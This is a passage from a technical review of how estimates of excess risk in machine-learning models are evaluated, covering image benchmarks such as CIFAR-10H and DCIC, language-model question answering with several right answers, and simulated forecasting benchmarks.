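Researchers can compare an estimate of excess risk with the excess risk itself by using repeated labels or simulations with known probabilities. Most published comparisons instead use substitute tasks that need only one label per input, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing training examples. Success at those tasks is poor evidence that a method measures excess risk. In direct tests, most current estimates rank inputs better than chance on images, but do little better than chance on questions with several right answers.

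### Ranking, size and average

An estimate of excess risk can be right about the ranking of inputs, the value at each input, or the average over many inputs.

Suppose three inputs have excess risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 nats. Estimates of 1, 2 and 6 nats rank them correctly but are ten times too large. Estimates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 nats have the right average but reverse the order. Only estimates that are correct at every input are sure to get both the ranking and the average right.

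A system that abstains on the worst tenth of its inputs only needs the estimates to rank inputs correctly, while one with a threshold in nats needs each estimate to be the right size. Measuring how far a model is from the best achievable loss requires an accurate average.

### What the usual tests reward

In out-of-distribution detection, a method has to tell inputs like those in training from inputs of another kind. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues work out the best possible score for this task. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, it is the ratio

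p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_in and p_out are the probability densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Neither the outcomes nor the predictions appear in this ratio. A straight line fitted to a curve, as in the first section, has its largest excess risk at the ends of the range, although training inputs are as common there as anywhere else. A score that depends only on how common inputs are would miss that error.

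Active learning aims to lower the retrained model's risk over all inputs. The best example to label next is the one with the largest expected error reduction, which is the average fall in that overall risk after the model trains on the new label. Suppose one label would correct the forecasts for a whole group of similar inputs. A rare group with an excess risk of 0.7 nats and a thousandth of all queries adds 0.0007 nats to the overall risk, while a common group with an excess of 0.05 nats and a tenth of all queries adds 0.005. An active learner should choose an example from the common group, but ranking by excess risk would put the rare group far higher, even if the estimates were perfect.

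The two aims coincide if the goal is to learn as much as possible about a correct Bayesian model's parameters from a single label. The best score is then the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which equals the model's expected excess risk under log loss.

Paplhám and colleagues built an artificial regression problem in which they could compute the best score for each task exactly, then compared the 20 per cent of inputs that each score ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap between the inputs with the most excess risk and those with the most total risk was 0.26, and no two tasks had an overlap above 0.35.

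They also used the true excess risk to choose training labels on real images. On DCIC, a collection of image datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, this worked about as well as random choice when each training image came with its full distribution of human labels. With one label per image, it typically lowered the average accuracy over the learning run by about 4 per cent. It beat random choice at guessing apparent age from photographs of faces. On both DCIC and the face photographs, choosing labels by standard scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally worked better. A perfect estimate of excess risk could therefore look mediocre in an active-learning benchmark.

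Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, varied the loss behind the uncertainty measure and also found that the best choice depends on the task. Mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, while an epistemic measure based on zero-one loss was best for active learning. For deciding when to abstain, the measure should ideally match the task's loss.

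### Ranking inputs by avoidable error

Paplhám and colleagues propose a test that uses excess risk directly, building on the abstaining predictor of *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*:

1. Sort the test inputs by the estimate, lowest first.
2. Accept a share of the inputs from the start of the list and compute their average excess risk.
3. Repeat for every share, from a single input to all of them, and average the results.
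4. Rescale so that sorting by the true excess gives 0 and a random order gives 1.

With two inputs whose excess risks are 0 and 1, the right order gives running averages of 0 and 0.5, which have a mean of 0.25. The wrong order gives 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75, and a random order has a mean of 0.5 on average. Rescaling sets the right order to 0 and a random order to 1, so the wrong order scores 2 and any score above 1 is worse than guessing.

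They tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 photographs, but the networks trained on one label per image. The table gives five of the methods, with ranks among the 14 in brackets. SWAG averages over networks sampled around the later stages of a training run. DDU uses the density of a network's internal features. Evidential networks and NatPN output a distribution over class probabilities.

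| Method | Detecting similar but unfamiliar images (AUROC) | Active learning (average accuracy) | Ranking by excess risk (0 is best) | Same test before rescaling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.831 (1) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.673 (13) | 0.438 (5) | 0.156 (4) |
| Evidential | 0.861 (5) | 0.807 (3) | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.798 (4) | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) |
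| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 0.725 (11) | 1.858 (14) | 0.514 (13) |

Deep ensembles ranked first in both of the usual tests, active learning and detection of similar but unfamiliar images, but eighth at finding excess risk. Across all 14 methods, the excess-risk ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking from each of the usual tests. Chance variation in training does not explain this, because excess-risk rankings from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.93. On the DCIC datasets, the median correlations with the excess-risk ranking were 0.21 for detection and −0.06 for active learning. The face photographs were a partial exception, with correlations of 0.64 for detection and −0.08 for active learning.

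The evidential network ranked its own errors best, but it had by far the worst score before rescaling. Rescaling removes the quality of the predictions from the score, so someone choosing a system needs the scores before and after rescaling. The result also fits Bengs and colleagues' criticism that the width of such a network's output distribution is arbitrary, because an arbitrary scale makes the estimates the wrong size but can leave their order intact.

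The ranking of the methods also depends on the choice of loss. When Paplhám and colleagues ranked them by excess risk under log loss, Brier score and zero-one loss, the pairwise correlations between the three rankings ranged from 0.25 to 0.44. A method that finds avoidable log loss may therefore be poor at finding avoidable classification errors.

Fifty labels per image give only an estimate of the true probabilities. For an image that people split between two classes, the sampling error raises the measured excess under log loss by about 0.01 nats on average. That is small next to the average excess of 0.34 nats for an ordinary network in this test. More labels would not remove any mistakes that the labellers had in common, because the test treats their answers as the truth.

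### Weighing noise against excess

Someone who deploys a model may want to limit both its total risk and its avoidable error. Suppose the aim is to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the average risk and the average excess of the accepted inputs below two set limits. Give risk a price a and excess a price b, neither of them negative. Accepting x then costs

a R(f, x) + b ER(f, x) = a A(x) + (a + b) ER(f, x)

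because the risk is the noise plus the excess. The best rule accepts every input whose cost is below some fixed amount. Dividing by 2a + b makes the two weights sum to one:

(1 − λ) A(x) + λ ER(f, x) ≤ τ, where λ = (a + b)/(2a + b)

Paplhám and colleagues prove that, ties aside, every optimal rule has this form, with λ between ½ and 1. Excess never gets less weight than noise because it counts towards both limits, while noise counts only towards the limit on total risk. If only the limit on total risk matters, λ is ½ and the rule rejects the inputs with the most total risk. If only the limit on excess matters, λ is 1.

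Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" for a blurred photograph, and the classifier predicts the same split. The noise is 0.693 nats and the excess is zero. A clear photograph of a cat has no noise, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the excess is 0.598 nats. When λ is ½, the rule rejects the blurred photograph before the clear one. When λ is above about 0.54, the order reverses.

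A method with good separate estimates of noise and excess could handle all these trade-offs by changing λ. But on most of the datasets, ranking the images by true risk or by true excess gave nearly the same order, so a single score would do almost as well. The orders clearly differed on two DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. For these, Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method's best weighted sum fell short of the optimal trade-offs, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. The median shortfalls were 0.40 and 0.28, only 4 and 9 per cent smaller than with the best single estimate. These figures overstate the methods' performance, because the weights were the best ones for the test data.

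### Whether the two estimates carry separate information

An earlier benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) raised doubts about separate estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty. As Paplhám and colleagues describe it, the benchmark compared nineteen methods on detecting unfamiliar inputs, abstaining, calibration and estimating label noise, and different methods did best at different tasks. It also compared the noise and epistemic estimates from each method. If the two carried separate information, their rankings of the inputs should be only weakly related, but on standard benchmarks their rank correlation was at least 0.78. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates captured the same notion of uncertainty.

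Paplhám and colleagues question that conclusion, because the true noise and the true excess can also rise and fall together. Suppose a network trained on single labels gives its top class a probability of 0.99 on every image. On images where the true probability is 1, the noise is zero and the excess is 0.01 nats, and on images where it is 0.7, the noise is 0.611 nats and the excess is 0.778. Exact estimates of the noise and the excess would then be perfectly correlated across these images.

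On CIFAR-10H, the true noise and the true excess had a rank correlation of 0.87. For networks trained on one label per image, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.68 across the DCIC datasets. A correlation of 0.78 between a method's two estimates would be slightly too low on CIFAR-10H and too high on every DCIC dataset, so the correlation alone does not show whether a method has failed.

The detailed results still give little reason to trust the labels "noise" and "epistemic". For 13 of the 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, the noise estimate ranked images by excess risk better than the epistemic estimate did, though most of the differences were small. The deep ensemble, for example, scored 0.450 with its noise estimate and 0.478 with its epistemic one, where lower is better. A noise estimate can rank excess risk well here because the networks also predicted the ambiguous images badly, so an estimate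 of either quantity could identify images that were high in both.

### Questions with several right answers

Tests of uncertainty in language models mostly use questions with one right answer, such as where Judi Dench was born. The noise is then zero, so the excess risk under log loss is −ln p, where p is the total probability that the model assigns to all wordings of the right answer.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why the entropy of a model's answers works well in this case. High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 0.80, so the excess is at least 0.22 nats.

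Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is 0.098 nats or less, one answer has a probability of at least 0.98. The excess is then at most 0.02 nats if that answer is right, but at least 3.9 nats if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss cannot make many errors that large. For example, if the average loss is 0.2 nats and the entropy is this low on half of all questions, the most probable answer is right on at least about 90 per cent of that half.

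This reasoning fails when several answers are right. Tomov and colleagues include a question that asks for one princess in the film *Frozen*, with true frequencies of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 nats and no excess. A model that says Elsa 99 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.06 nats but an excess of 0.89 nats. Low entropy is not a sign of knowledge here, because knowing the answer means matching the true frequencies.

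Tomov and colleagues estimated answer frequencies by searching the English Wikipedia for passages that mention both a question's subject and a candidate answer. A second language model checked whether each passage stated the fact. For Elsa and Anna, the counts were 188 and 91. The researchers did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other text collections gave similar frequencies for most questions.

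They then tested seven estimators on six language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each score below is the probability that, of two questions, the one with more excess risk gets the higher estimate, so 0.5 is chance. Each range spans the six models' scores. TriviaQA has one right answer per question.

| Estimator | What it uses | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | spread of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
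| Maximum sentence probability | probability of one answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | spread of answers, with more weight on relevant words | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | effect of misleading context on the answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | the model's internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
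| Mutual information | disagreement among three language models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information was among the best estimators on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on MAQA. The probes are small models trained to predict the excess risk itself, much like an error predictor. They had the highest scores on MAQA for most of the language models, but still ranked many pairs of questions wrongly. Iterative prompting did no better than the rest, although its designers intended it for questions with several answers.

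The test's main weakness is that it defines the true probability of an answer by how often Wikipedia mentions it, which may not be how often a model should give that answer, especially after training to follow instructions. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. Random errors in the frequencies would also push every score towards 0.5. But they would not push scores below 0.5, and many of the estimators scored below it on the most ambiguous questions, ranking them in reverse.

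Grünefeld and colleagues tested language models with an estimate that needs less compute, the squared length of the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to the model's weights. They used it to predict whether an answer was correct, which does not require answer frequencies. Adding the noise estimate to the gradient estimate gave an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The combination was close to chance on TriviaQA, so an estimate can fail even when questions have one right answer.

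### Evidence on size and average

These tests are all about ranking, and there is much less evidence on the other two standards. The table includes results from earlier sections.

| Method | Ranking by excess | Size at each input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement and mutual information | fair on images, near chance on ambiguous questions | no support, since shared error and training settings change the scale | right in theory if the prior and model are correct |
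| Error predictor (DEUP) | good on some noiseless problems | no measured result with noisy outcomes | depends on a separate noise estimate |
| Separate rescaling of noise and disagreement | no direct test | supported for total uncertainty only | supported for total uncertainty only |
| Averages over regions (Melo and colleagues) | useful for deciding when to call a stronger model | only as an average for each region | approaches the truth if the regions become fine enough |

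Rescaling comes closest to addressing size. The two-constant correction of Heiss and colleagues also made prediction sets (lists of classes meant to contain the right one with a given probability) up to 20 per cent smaller. *CLEAR*, by Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, applies the same idea to regression. Across 17 datasets, its intervals were on average 28.3 and 17.5 per cent narrower than those of two baselines that each calibrated one component, while still containing the intended share of outcomes.

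Both results concern the total of noise and excess risk, so they cannot show that a method has divided that total correctly, and neither can a low log loss.

Agreement with a Bayesian posterior is also weaker evidence than it may appear. On small artificial problems, the gradient estimate of Grünefeld and colleagues had rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.99 with posterior variances from a long simulation. But the estimate assumes that every weight is equally uncertain and does not determine the overall scale. The posterior variance is only the expected excess risk under the model, which may differ from the actual excess risk.

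Simulated worlds make the average excess directly measurable. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) generates short memos about, for example, papers under peer review or companies that may default on their debts. Hidden factors decide each outcome, and the memo reveals only some of them, so the exact probability given the memo follows from the simulation's rules. For one company, the chance of default is 0.123. If the forecast were 0.2, the noise would be 0.373 nats and the excess only 0.021, which would be hard to detect from observed outcomes.

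The comparison covers 16 current models, each of which saw 25 memos with known outcomes before making a forecast. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average excess risk on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on credit risk. Some excess risk is unavoidable in practice for any model, because 25 examples cannot fully reveal the simulation's rules. Jev, a model designed for decisions, improved on both tasks when given more examples. The comparison measures how much excess risk the models have, but not whether they can estimate it themselves.

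Dai and colleagues also used the exact probabilities to check methods that estimate the Bayes error, which is the noise under zero-one loss. On peer review and credit risk, estimates based on the labels of similar memos often remained too high even with 4,000 examples. Subtracting such an estimate from a model's error rate would understate how much the model could improve.
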